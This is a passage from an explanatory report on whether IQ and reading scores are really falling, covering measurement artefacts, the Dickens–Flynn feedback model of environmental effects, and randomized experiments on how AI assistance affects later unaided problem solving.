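Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this reasoning to five data sets in which researchers had reported a Flynn effect. Invariance failed because scores on some parts of the tests had changed too much or too little for the broad abilities behind them to explain. The gains therefore could not come from those abilities alone.

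If we dismiss the recent falls because the tests did not measure ability in the same way across generations, we must also discount part of the twentieth-century rise. The evidence that schooling raises IQ is less vulnerable to this problem, because the study of Norway's school reform compared young men of similar ages who took the same test at about the same time. An outdated word in the test would be equally outdated for all of them.

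The Norwegian decline is more vulnerable to measurement problems. Nordmo and colleagues point out that the army has used the same test since 1954. New questions therefore can't have caused the decline, but men born in 1990 had to find synonyms for words chosen before most of their parents were born. Comparing brothers doesn't remove this problem.

Nordmo and colleagues used a statistical model in which the year of testing could affect each part of the test directly, as well as through general ability, and traced the decline to vocabulary and arithmetic. Scores on the two may have fallen for different reasons. Words go out of use, but long division hasn't changed since 1954, though a question may mention prices or units that have become unfamiliar. Men who do worse at it have probably lost the skill or never acquired it. When the year affects parts of the test directly (a failure of invariance),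 the total score is a poor guide to general ability across cohorts, but real abilities may still have changed.

### Changes in who takes the test

An average can also fall because different people take the test. This is less likely with conscript data, but still possible. Norway tested nearly every young man until 2008, and the army then began to screen some out before the test and to include women, according to a summary of the work by Nordmo and colleagues. The slight recovery among Norwegian men born in 1990 and 1991 may not be real, because it dates from about the time of this change.

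Surveys that anyone can join are much less reliable. Dworak and colleagues used a free online personality survey that people found through search engines, social media or websites about psychology. Their sample was 394,378 adults who had grown up in the United States and took the survey between 2006 and 2018. About 65% were women, the median age was 29, and 36% were attending college. Each person received a random selection from a pool of 35 reasoning questions, which grew to 60 by 2011. The researchers compared people of the same age in different years, for example 18-year-olds in 2006 with 18-year-olds in each later year.

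The table converts their results for people aged 18 to 60 into IQ points.

| Ability | Years | Average change per year, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns similar to Raven's | 2006–2018 | −0.14 |
| Letter and number series, 8 questions | 2006–2018 | −0.18 |
| Letter and number series, 9 questions | 2011–2018 | 0.00 |
| Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.03 |
| Rotating three-dimensional shapes | 2011–2018 | +0.45 |
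| First 35 questions combined | 2006–2018 | −0.20 |
| All 60 questions combined | 2011–2018 | −0.14 |

Scores on the first 35 questions fell by a little over two points in 12 years. They fell fastest among people aged 18 to 24, by at least 0.3 points a year. Northwestern University's press release about the study, *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), reported that verbal reasoning had also dropped, but the comparison by age shows no drop in it.

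The uneven pattern counts against the simplest explanation, that the survey attracted less able people each year, because scores should then have fallen on everything, including rotation. But the survey could have attracted people with different strengths who were no less able overall. The steep fall among the youngest might mean that young adults had changed, or that a link shared on social media in 2018 reached a different kind of student than a web search did in 2006.

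The fall in the combined score after 2011 is also puzzling, because scores on letter and number series were flat and scores on rotation rose. Pattern and verbal scores may have fallen faster in those years than over the whole period, or the mix of questions may have changed. The combined score is the share of questions a person got right, so it would drop if later participants happened to get more hard questions.

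Later participants were better educated than earlier ones, which makes a decline more surprising. The decline also appeared among people with the same level of education, but such comparisons can mislead. For example, more school-leavers might start going to university. If these extra students are stronger than those who still don't go but weaker than the average graduate, average ability falls in both groups, although nobody's ability has changed.

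The same problem affects a study of American vocabulary by Jean Twenge and colleagues, which Dworak and colleagues summarise. Allowing for education, adults' scores fell by the equivalent of 1.2 IQ points a decade between 1974 and 2016. The decline was similar at all ages, with little difference between birth cohorts. If outdated words were the main cause, young adults' scores should have fallen most, because older people learned those words when they were common. The similar decline across ages is therefore some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive. A person's age and the year of the test together determine the year of birth, so no statistical model can separate the effects of all three without further assumptions.

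American children have done better than these adults. The children's maths scores in a long-running national survey rose by up to 0.33 points a year between 1986 and 2012.

### New formats and old norms

When a test changes format for everyone at once, as the Danish conscript test did when it moved from paper to computer, researchers can't separate the effect of the new format from a change in the people taking it. If the Danish army had randomly assigned men to the paper or computer version for one year, it could have measured the effect of the format and subtracted it. This problem affects PISA less, because most countries had moved it to computers by 2015, before its steepest fall in reading.

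New versions of a test usually contain new questions. Dworak and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis that found that only some versions of the Wechsler tests measure ability in the same way. For the others, a difference in scores could come from the questions, the cohort or both.

The measured trend also depends on which people are tested to set the norms. The publisher of the third version of the Wechsler test for adults used stricter rules for excluding people from its sample. In 2007 Russell estimated that this sample had therefore scored too high compared with earlier ones, and that the rise in American scores might appear to stop as early as 2004. The high-scoring sample would exaggerate the earlier gain and make the next generation look worse by comparison, even if it was just as able.

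Outdated norms have the opposite effect when scores are rising. The Wechsler test for children went without new norms between 1947 and 1972. According to Graham (2001), this caused the number of American children officially counted as intellectually disabled to drop from 8.8 million to 2.6 million. If ability began to fall, more people would score below the cutoff for intellectual disability under outdated norms, while updating the norms would hide the decline.

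### Less effort

Scores also fall if people stop trying. The OECD says that students do not revise for PISA and that it has no effect on their grades, so they have little to lose by rushing. It defines "hasty readers" as students who hurry through a text and give quick but wrong answers, and reports that their share nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 25 points over the same period.

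The increase in hasty readers can explain only a small part of this fall, because their share rose by less than 4.5 percentage points. To pull the average down by 25 points, each additional hasty reader would have to lose more than 550 points, on a scale whose standard deviation was originally 100. Even a large loss of 100 points each would lower the average by less than 4.5 points. The total effect of low effort could be larger, since many other students may have tried a little less without rushing enough to count as hasty.

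Tiredness during the test doesn't seem to explain the fall in reading scores. The OECD assigns test booklets at random, so some students take reading in the first hour and others in the second. Those who take it in the second hour score more than ten points lower on average. If students were tiring more quickly than they used to, this gap would have grown. But the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that the gap has not widened, and that the fall since 2018 was more often than not steeper among students who took reading first.

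The kind of task may matter more. The education writer Carl Hendrick notes in *The Great Reading Recession* (2026), a commentary on the results, that the losses seem concentrated in tasks that require sustained reading of a long text. Hendrick blames schools that teach reading as a set of skills and neglect knowledge, and doesn't think students have become less capable. Singapore is evidence against blaming phones alone, since it has very high smartphone use and the best reading scores. The OECD tentatively suggests that students read less for pleasure and have become used to skimming social media.

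Evidence about attention doesn't point to a general loss of concentration. The meta-analysis *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2024) found that performance on attention tests improved between 1990 and 2021. But these tests usually take only minutes, so people could do better on them and still have less patience for a long document.

Lower effort on a test is only a measurement artefact if people still make an effort elsewhere. For example, a student might rush through PISA because it doesn't count, but read a tenancy agreement carefully. Losing the patience for any long text would be a real decline, even in a student who could still understand one. Researchers could check whether the ability is intact by paying some students for correct answers. If their scores recovered, the students had the ability but lacked a reason to use it. That would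 be only partly reassuring for oversight, because someone who checks an AI agent's 40-page report has to read it properly without a bonus for each mistake found.

Finnish conscripts' scores fell by two points between 1997 and 2009, and lower effort could also have contributed. A young man who hopes to avoid a demanding posting has little reason to do his best. If this attitude became more common, average scores would fall even if ability hadn't changed, and we couldn't tell the difference from the averages alone.

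### Practice and hidden help from AI

Practice can raise scores without improving the ability a test is meant to measure. A person who has solved dozens of pattern puzzles knows to look for shapes that rotate, or that add up along a row. Someone who reasons equally well but has never seen such a puzzle must work this out during the test. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suspected that growing familiarity with tests had produced some of the twentieth-century gains. If people are now becoming less familiar with tests, scores would fall even if ability stayed the same, whereas growing familiarity would hide a decline in ability.

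Dworak and colleagues excluded people who said they had taken the survey before, but participants could still have practiced, because the questions came from a public collection and similar puzzles are easy to find online. Practice with three-dimensional games or design software might also explain the rise in rotation scores. That would be a real gain in a narrow skill, but it wouldn't show that people reason better in general.

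AI creates a newer way to hide a decline, because people who take an unsupervised test at home can paste the questions into a chatbot and copy the answers. If one in ten test-takers did so and gained 30 points each, the average would rise by three points, enough to cancel a fall as large as the one in Norway's averages. The OECD reports that 46% of students in its member countries now use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, so many of them could easily use one on an unsupervised test. Chatbots can't have affected the survey by Dworak and colleagues, which ended in 2018. Armies and PISA test people under supervision, which makes cheating much harder.

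Secret use of AI on unsupervised tests would also grow in the same years, and among the same people, as any harm that AI does to unaided performance. Scores could then hold steady or rise while people were getting worse. To check for this, researchers could test a random part of the sample in person, without phones, and compare their scores with everyone else's.

### General ability or particular abilities?

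A fall in general ability should lower scores on nearly every kind of mental test, with the largest drops on the tests that depend on it most. None of the declines fits this pattern well. French scores held steady except on questions about cultural knowledge, Norwegian scores fell mainly on vocabulary and arithmetic, and the Americans in the online survey got better at rotating shapes. The earlier rise in scores was uneven too. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite a meta-analysis of more than 17,000 people in which scores tended to rise less on tests that reflect general ability more closely, though the correlation was modest (−0.38).

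This pattern leaves little evidence that general ability has fallen, but it doesn't prove that general ability has held steady. The Norwegian test has only three parts. If a fall in general ability took two points off each part, while growing familiarity with puzzles added two points to the figure puzzles, scores on the figure puzzles would be flat and scores on vocabulary and arithmetic would each be down by two. The result would be the same if general ability had not changed and men had only become worse at vocabulary and arithmetic. Researchers can use a statistical model to tell these explanations apart only if they assume that some part of the test still measures what it used to.

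Two separate losses seem more likely, because the alternative requires practice to cancel the decline almost exactly. Outdated words and digital tools for calculation would also explain why these two parts in particular fell. A test with ten or more varied parts would give a firmer answer, because the alternative would then require the same coincidence on several parts.

The answer affects which oversight tasks are at risk. A person who is bad at arithmetic might miss a wrong total in an AI-written budget but still notice that the budget's reasoning makes no sense. Someone whose general ability has fallen would be more likely to miss both.

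The table lists the main reported declines, the errors that could have distorted each one, and what remains after allowing for them.

| Reported decline | Possible errors | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Norway: 2.9 IQ points, men born 1975 to 1989 | Outdated words; missing scores, which hide part of the fall | Probably a real loss of skill at arithmetic, and perhaps some loss of vocabulary. No clear fall in general ability |
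| Denmark: about 1.9 points, men born 1980 to 2000 | Move from paper to computer; more men excused, which may hide part of the fall | A small decline of uncertain size |
| Finland: 2.0 points, 1997 to 2009 | Outdated questions; less effort | Lower scores, for unknown reasons |
| France: 3.8 points, 1999 to 2008–09 | Outdated knowledge questions; only 79 people | Almost nothing |
| United States, online adults: about 2.3 points, 2006 to 2018 | Self-selected participants; changes in the mix of questions | Weak evidence of a fall in abstract reasoning among young adults, alongside a rise in spatial rotation |
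| United States, adult vocabulary: 1.2 points a decade, 1974 to 2016 | Outdated words; changes in who goes to university | Possibly a real fall in vocabulary |
| PISA reading, OECD countries: 25 PISA points, 2018 to 2025 | Less effort | A large fall in how well students read under test conditions. No direct evidence about general ability |

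## How could a small change in surroundings produce a large change in ability?

Average IQ scores have changed by many points within a few generations, yet twin studies seem to show that surroundings explain little of the difference in IQ between adults. Dickens and Flynn built their model to explain how both findings could be true. If they are right, a change in surroundings that looks too weak to matter could greatly change a population's average score.

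### The puzzle

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that is associated with differences in their genes. It does not measure how firmly genes fix the trait. *The Paradox of Intelligence* (Sauce and Matzel, 2018) gives the example of fingers. Genes determine that people have five on each hand, but the heritability of the number of fingers is very low, because most missing fingers result from accidents or complications before birth. There is no gene for voting, yet voting in elections has a heritability of 0.53.

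Researchers usually estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins have nearly all their genes in common, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more, genes are the likely reason. A simple formula turns the difference into an estimate:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

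*Can GE-Covariance Originating in Phenotype to Environment Transmission Account for the Flynn Effect?* (de Kort, Dolan and colleagues, 2014) reports IQ correlations of 0.80 for identical and 0.50 for fraternal Dutch twins aged about 12, which gives an estimated heritability of 0.60. The estimate from the same children's scores at five and a half is only 0.26. Estimates for adults go as high as 0.8.

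In 1973 Arthur Jensen used a heritability of 75% to estimate how much of the 15-point gap between the average IQ scores of black and white Americans surroundings could explain. Surroundings accounted for the remaining 25% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so improving someone's surroundings by one standard deviation would raise IQ by only half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. By this calculation, surroundings could explain the whole gap only if those of the average black American were two standard deviations worse than those of the average white American, which Jensen thought implausible.

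Flynn then applied the same arithmetic to the gains between generations. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Dickens and Flynn, 2001) explains that the average member of the new generation would have needed surroundings as good as those of the top 0.1% of the previous one. That was implausible, but scores had risen much too fast for genes to be the cause, so there had to be a mistake in the arithmetic.

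### How a small advantage grows

Jensen's calculation wrongly treats people's surroundings as unrelated to their genes. Flynn and Dickens use basketball to show how the two are connected, and how a small physical advantage can become a large difference in skill. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average will probably be a little better at the game. Children tend to enjoy what they are good at, so this child plays more, improves, gets into the school team and receives professional coaching.

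Most of that difference came from practice and coaching, but it would show up as genetic in a twin study. Identical twins raised apart would both be tall, play a lot and get coaching, so they would end up about equally good.

Something similar may happen with mental ability. A child who finds schoolwork slightly easier than others do gets praise for it, reads more and joins a higher stream. A classmate who is better at sport does the minimum schoolwork and never reads for pleasure. The two attend the same school, but their surroundings within it are very different. Very young children have less choice, but they can still affect how adults treat them. *Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors* describes how a toddler with a larger vocabulary or more interest in books may draw warmer and more responsive care from parents.

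This feedback within one person's life is the individual multiplier. Dickens and Flynn also propose a social multiplier, which works through other people. Suppose television makes basketball popular, so more people play and the average player gets better. A few learn to shoot with either hand, and others copy them. Anyone who wants to stand out must now learn to pass with either hand as well, and soon many players can do that too. Each time the average rises, every player has to improve to keep up. In the same way, people whose employers, relatives and friends have become better at abstract reasoning have to do more of it themselves.

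Television is the trigger in this example. The model does not specify which triggers raised IQ. For the period until about 1950, Flynn and Dickens tentatively suggest longer and better schooling, nutrition and control of disease. For the period after that, they suggest smaller families, jobs that required more initiative, and more demanding leisure, such as chess or video games.

### The equations

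Dickens (2008), in *What is g?*, a talk to specialists in mental testing, reduces the individual multiplier to two equations:

M(t) = aG + bE(t)

E(t) = cM(t−1) + e(t)

M is a person's measured ability, G is genetic endowment and E is the quality of the surroundings, all expressed as differences from the population average. The letter t marks the period, such as a year. In the first equation, a and b are the direct effects of genes and surroundings on ability. In the second, c is how much a person's ability in one period improves the surroundings in the next, and e is everything else that affects the surroundings, such as a good teacher or a basketball enthusiast next door. Jensen's calculation is the special case in which c is zero.

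The social multiplier adds another influence on the surroundings, P, which stands for the average IQ of the people around someone. In simplified form:

E(t) = cM(t−1) + dP(t−1) + e(t)

Now suppose that e improves permanently for everybody. Average ability rises, which improves people's surroundings, which raises ability again, by a smaller amount each time. When the process has settled, ability no longer differs from one period to the next. Average genes have not changed, so G drops out, and P has risen by as much as M. Writing Δ for the total change in an average:

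ΔM = b(cΔM + dΔM + Δe)

Collecting the terms in ΔM gives:

ΔM = bΔe ÷ (1 − bc − bd)

The numerator, bΔe, is what the trigger does directly. The product bc is the individual feedback, meaning the part of a one-point gain in ability that returns as a further gain in the next period through the person's own surroundings. The product bd is the same thing for other people's ability. In words:

final change = trigger ÷ (1 − individual feedback − social feedback)

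If the individual feedback is 0.5 and the social feedback is 0.25, the denominator is 0.25 and the multiplier is 4, so a trigger worth two points eventually raises the average by eight.

The two feedbacks must add up to less than 1, or ability would grow without limit. A total of 0.5 doubles a trigger's effect, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. When the total is close to 1, a modest error in measuring it can therefore produce a large error in the predicted change.

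### Why passing advantages fade

The table shows how a two-point advantage carries through the equations, using the same invented values of 0.5 and 0.25. A single person's gain does not noticeably change the average, so it produces no social feedback.

| Advantage worth two points | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, first period only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
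| One person, permanent | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Everyone, first period only | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Everyone, permanent | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8 |

If the basketball enthusiast next door moves away after a year, the child plays a little less, gets slightly worse compared with others, and so has less reason to play, and the earlier gain gradually fades. But a permanent advantage adds its two points in every period, and the feedback adds more. Genes are permanent in this sense, and so are changes that affect a whole society for decades, such as longer schooling.

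Most differences in surroundings between people of the same generation are temporary, which is why surroundings look weaker in twin studies than they are. Suppose that genes and each year's luck with surroundings have equally large direct effects. Without feedback, heritability would be 50%. An individual feedback of 0.5 doubles the effect of genes, which quadruples the variance they produce. The variance from luck grows by only a third, because luck changes every year. Genes would then account for 4 ÷ (4 + 1.33), or 75%, of the variance, which is the figure Jensen used.

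But in this example, permanently improving everyone's surroundings by one standard deviation of that yearly luck would raise average IQ by 13 points, or by 26 with a social feedback of 0.25. Jensen's method gives a rise of 7.5 points. With the social feedback, a 15-point rise would need an improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations, which would make the average person about as lucky in their surroundings as someone at the 72nd percentile of the previous generation. Jensen's method would require two standard deviations, or the 98th percentile.

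Two well-known findings fit this account. Children gain IQ points in preschool programmes, but Dickens notes that most of the gain is gone a few years after the programme ends. In childhood, adopted children's IQs resemble those of their adoptive families, but most studies find no clear resemblance by late adolescence, when young people have more control over how they spend their time.

Fade-out has other possible explanations, though. Children who missed a preschool programme may catch up once they start school, which would close the gap even if the children who attended lost nothing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to track both groups' surroundings as well as their scores.

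### From one ability to many

The original model has only one mental ability. Dickens (2007) extended it to several in a draft paper, *What is g?*. In this version, people divide their time between undemanding activities and a demanding one, such as university or a difficult job, which exercises many abilities at once. Someone who is good at any one of these abilities is more likely to get into the demanding activity, and then practises them all.

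Height, speed and coordination might be unrelated in toddlers. But teenagers who play a lot of basketball will be better than others at shooting, passing and dribbling, so scores on these skills will correlate. Dickens proved that the same process can produce a general ability factor in test scores even if no single property of the brain causes it.

The extended model can account for the uneven changes described earlier, in which scores rose most on abstract puzzles and Norwegian scores later fell on vocabulary and arithmetic. If people spend more time on demanding activities, all their abilities should improve, especially those most closely related to general ability. But the activities can also change. Dickens imagines basketball games that last twice as long, with no player allowed to return after leaving the court. Players would train for endurance, which would improve far more than their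 shooting. In the same way, work and school could start to require more abstract reasoning and less mental arithmetic, and scores would change unevenly. Feedback is therefore compatible with both even and uneven changes in scores, which makes the extended model harder to refute.

Feedback between abilities also makes the multiplier larger. A person who gets worse at one skill may give up activities that exercise several others. For example, a student who struggles with arithmetic might drop physics and so miss years of practice at abstract reasoning. If this is common, losing a narrow skill could lower general ability.

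### A test on Dutch twins

De Kort and colleagues tried to measure the individual feedback. They used IQ scores from 261 pairs of identical twins and 301 pairs of fraternal twins, tested at average ages of 5.5, 6.8, 9.7 and 12.2. Their statistical model allowed a child's ability at one test to affect the child's surroundings at the next, and one twin's ability to affect the other's surroundings.

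A twin who was one IQ point ahead at one test had surroundings worth an estimated 0.385 of a point more at the next, and a co-twin who was one point ahead added another 0.070. An improvement that reaches all children raises both twins, so the two effects add up to a total feedback of 0.455.

De Kort and colleagues then calculated how much this feedback could raise average IQ. They assumed that children's surroundings had improved between the 1960s and the 1990s by enough to add 3.68 points directly at the first test and 3.26 points at each later one. Average IQ at age 12 would then rise by 3.68 points with feedback at a quarter of its estimated strength, and by 5.77 points at full strength. They report the ratio of these gains as 1.57. For performance IQ, the non-verbal part of the tests, the ratio was 1.7.

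The factor of 1.57 compares strong feedback with weak feedback. The multiplier in the Dickens–Flynn model compares feedback with none at all, and the same figures are enough to work it out. The average gain at each test is the direct gain plus 0.455 times the previous one:

- age 5.5: 3.68
- age 6.8: 3.26 + (0.455 × 3.68) = 4.93
- age 9.7: 3.26 + (0.455 × 4.93) = 5.50
- age 12.2: 3.26 + (0.455 × 5.50) = about 5.77

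Without feedback, the gain at age 12 would be the direct 3.26 points, so the multiplier is 5.77 ÷ 3.26, or about 1.77. If the process continued indefinitely, the multiplier would reach 1 ÷ (1 − 0.455), or 1.83. Most of the growth has therefore happened by age 12.

A multiplier of 1.77 is useful but modest. Triggers would still have to directly supply about five of the nine points that the Flynn effect usually adds in 30 years. The estimate is also imprecise, because the margin of error on the figure of 0.385 runs from about 0.13 to 0.64, which would put the long-run multiplier between 1.3 and 3.4.

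The study leaves out the social multiplier. The effect of one twin on the other can't be used to estimate the effect of a whole society's rising average. If the social multiplier is real, the total would be larger than 1.77.

A more basic difficulty is that De Kort and colleagues did not directly measure the children's surroundings, such as the books at home or the quality of their schools. They inferred the surroundings from how scores correlated between twins and over time. A standard model without feedback fitted those correlations about as well, although the statistical criteria slightly favoured the one with feedback. The two models conflict on how much genes alone contribute. At age 12, the standard model attributes 54% of the variance to genes, while the model with feedback attributes 21% to genes alone and 33% to the tendency of genes and surroundings to go together.

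To estimate the feedback, De Kort and colleagues had to leave out the twins' shared family surroundings as a separate influence. Only about 30% of the identical twins and 38% of the fraternal twins had a full-scale IQ score from the second test. They describe their use of the data as illustrative.

It is also uncertain whether the result applies to adults, who oversee AI. Dickens expects the correlation between genes and surroundings to grow with age, because adults choose more of their own surroundings. But De Kort and colleagues suggest that feedback weakens in adolescence. Feedback makes twins' surroundings more alike, and twin studies find that shared surroundings matter less as children grow up.

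### What simulated twins add

In *Phenotype–environment correlations in longitudinal twin models*, Beam and Turkheimer (2013) simulated 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal twin pairs, so they knew the true causes of every score. They followed a made-up trait over five occasions. Genes, shared surroundings and individual surroundings each accounted for a third of the trait's variance at first. On every later occasion, the differences between twins in a pair affected the surroundings each twin met next.

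With a feedback of 0.40, close to the Dutch estimate, fraternal twins became steadily less similar. The slightly stronger twin got slightly better surroundings, which widened the gap. Identical twins had no genetic difference to enlarge, so they stayed as similar as before. The heritability calculated with the usual twin formula therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.47, although the direct effect of genes had not changed. With a feedback of 0.10, it rose from 0.21 to 0.28. A standard twin model fitted the simulated data well even though it left out the feedback.

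The Dutch scores show that the heritability of IQ rises with age. Jensen and J. Philippe Rushton complained that Dickens and Flynn had no evidence that genes and surroundings become more closely linked as people grow up. *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)* (Dickens, 2009) argues that rising heritability is itself such evidence, and that Jensen had once explained it in the same way. The simulation shows that feedback alone could produce the rise, but it can't show that feedback is the actual cause, because genes that begin to affect the brain only in later childhood would also raise heritability.

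DNA studies have not settled the question either. According to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*, known genetic variants typically account for only 20–30% of the variation in intelligence and educational attainment, much less than twin studies attribute to genes. Sauce and Matzel argue that the interaction between genes and surroundings helps explain the shortfall. But the feedback that Dickens and Flynn describe probably can't explain much of it. A variant that raises IQ by making people more likely to read would still be more common among people with high IQs, so a DNA study could find it.

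### Objections to the model

The psychologist John Loehlin objected that the model has no memory. In his example, a child learns to ride a bicycle at 5 and doesn't touch one again until 20 (Education Week, 2002). Because ability in the model depends only on genes and current surroundings, the 20-year-old would have to learn from scratch. Loehlin also complained that the equations do not specify how long a period lasts or allow for differences between stages of development. Dickens answered that the model was deliberately simple and that more detail would change its overall behaviour very little.

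Memory, however, can make ability grow without limit in this model. Suppose 30% of a person's advantage carries over from one period to the next without any help from the surroundings. This share is added to the feedback in the denominator. With feedbacks of 0.5 and 0.25, the total is 1.05, which is above 1, so ability would keep growing. Dickens and Flynn later replied that IQ does not persist strongly enough to cause this problem. Their reply is hard to check, because a person whose IQ stays the same for 20 years may also have kept the same sort of job and friends, so the stability could come from memory or from the surroundings.

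In *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, Rowe and Rodgers (2002) argued that if able people get better surroundings, and those surroundings increase their advantage, the spread of IQs should have grown as the average rose. Dickens and Flynn replied that the link between IQ and surroundings has not become much stronger over time, so the spread need not have grown.

The equations support this reply. A trigger that improves everyone's surroundings equally raises all scores by the same amount and leaves the differences between people unchanged. The spread of scores grows only if the feedback becomes stronger. In Denmark the spread shrank while the average rose, which is evidence against a large increase in feedback there. This casts doubt on the factor of 1.57, which De Kort and colleagues obtained by assuming that feedback quadrupled between the 1960s and the 1990s.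 The multiplier of 1.77 does not require any increase in feedback.

*Resolving the IQ paradox* (Mingroni, 2007) proposed that the rise in IQ scores came instead from heterosis, the genetic benefit to children whose parents married outside their own village or kin. Height, head size, short-sightedness and autism had also increased, and a genetic cause could explain all these trends. Dickens called this the critics' best argument but gave several reasons to doubt it. Americans stopped growing taller in about 1952, while their IQs kept rising. In Norway, height rose most among the tallest men, but IQ rose most among the lowest scorers. The increase in autism may reflect more diagnosis. The estimated effect of heterosis on IQ is also too small to explain the rise.

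Heterosis also can't explain why the Norwegian comparison of brothers found that scores rose within families as well, among men born before 1975. Heterosis and feedback are still compatible explanations. If heterosis did contribute somewhere else, feedback would enlarge its effect like that of any other lasting change, as De Kort and colleagues point out.

Mingroni also criticised the social multiplier as too vague to quantify, and as circular, because average IQ raises individual IQ, which raises average IQ. Dickens answered the charge of circularity well: scientists often study causes that act on each other, and they solve the equations for both at once, as in the derivation above. On vagueness, he replied that the social multiplier is a network effect, and that economists already have methods for estimating how much people's achievements depend on the people around them. His reply shows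 that the social multiplier could be measured, but it doesn't provide a measurement for IQ.

### What researchers have and have not measured

There is an estimate of the individual feedback for Dutch children aged 5 to 12, but its margins of error are wide and an alternative model fits nearly as well. There is no comparable estimate of the social feedback. Flynn and Dickens report that, in the model, plausible triggers could produce gains of 20 points in a generation, but this result depends on how much feedback they assume.

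The multiplier depends heavily on the missing number, the social feedback. With the Dutch figure of 0.385 for individual feedback, the multiplier for a child without a twin is 1.6 if there is no social feedback, 2.4 if the social feedback is 0.2, and 4.7 if it is 0.4. The social feedback may also differ between groups, because P depends on whom a person spends time with. Someone who moves to a country with lower average scores but mixes only with highly educated colleagues would be affected little.

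The size of the triggers is also uncertain. Studies such as the one of Norway's school reform measure the total effect of a change on people's scores some years later. The 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling therefore already include whatever individual feedback had built up by the time the army tested the men. Multiplying that figure by the individual multiplier would count that feedback twice.

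### Why the model also allows falls

Mingroni also objected that the social multiplier can't be used to predict whether IQ will rise or fall. Dickens agreed, but replied that it isn't meant for that. A multiplier enlarges an initial change in either direction. If work, school or leisure became less demanding, people would get less practice, expect less of one another and choose easier activities, and average IQ would fall by more than the direct effect of the change.

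With the multiplier of 1.77, a trigger that directly lowered scores by 1.6 points could produce a total fall of 2.9 points, the size of the drop in Norway's averages. For feedback to amplify the trigger this much, the trigger would have to last and affect most people. AI assistance might meet both conditions, but a few weeks of relying on a chatbot would be a temporary influence, like the neighbour who moves away.

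Retirement may be a small example of a fall in ability. In Northeastern University's *Labor market economist studies changes in IQ* (2009), Dickens says that IQ generally dips when people retire. Leaving work removes a large source of mental demands, usually for good, so under the model we would expect a decline. But some people retire because they are ill, and Dickens adds that nobody knows how much of the dip comes from failing health.

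Loehlin's cyclist is a reason to think ability could fall more slowly than it rises. In the equations, an adult whose surroundings become less demanding loses ability at the same rate as one in better surroundings gains it. But real adults remember much of what they have learned. Children who grow up after the demands have gone never learned those skills, so a fall might appear first in the scores of the young.

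## Do people reason worse after AI help is taken away?

Feedback between people's ability and their surroundings can only amplify a decline that something else started, so AI assistance could trigger a decline only by weakening people directly. Researchers test for this by giving AI help to some members of a group and then having everyone work without it. They assign the help at random because people who choose to use AI may already differ from people who don't. In the best-known of these experiments, people who had used AI did worse afterwards than those who hadn't, but other experiments found no harm or even a benefit.

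### Fifteen minutes of fractions or reading

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three short online experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so a user only had to type "answer?" to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on right answers, and anyone could skip a problem without penalty.

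People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of these problems, 20% compared with 11%.

This comparison has a serious flaw. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could solve three by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of the AI group. If people who struggle with fractions were equally common in both groups, about 44 more people should have been removed from the AI group. In the extreme case where those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the other 141 solved 75% of them, slightly more than the people who worked alone. The real distortion was probably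 smaller, but it's impossible to tell from the data how much smaller.

Liu and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 667 people, to remove this flaw. Everyone began with three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who failed all three or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the opening problems and disappeared before the final three problems, so that both groups lost something.

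This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, which is one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.36. That would be three points on an IQ test, but this test consisted of three fraction problems. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

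The third experiment tested reading instead of fractions. Its 201 participants answered questions about pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about bus lanes or library fines. They answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions (8% compared with 1%). Skips included answers given too quickly for the person to have read the texts.

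At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The table compares their answers with their performance.

| Use of the assistant | People | Final problems solved | Change from opening problems, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | +5 |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 |
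| None available (control group) | 277 | 77% | +1 |

The loss was concentrated in the 61% who mainly asked for answers. But people chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. The 37 people who ignored the assistant worked alone, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The assistant can't have caused that difference, so people who turned down help were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Likewise, people who asked for answers may have been less determined from the start. All the groups did about equally well on the opening problems, but those were only three one-step fraction problems, too few and too simple to measure skill precisely, and they measure determination even less well.

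### How a gap can open without anyone getting worse

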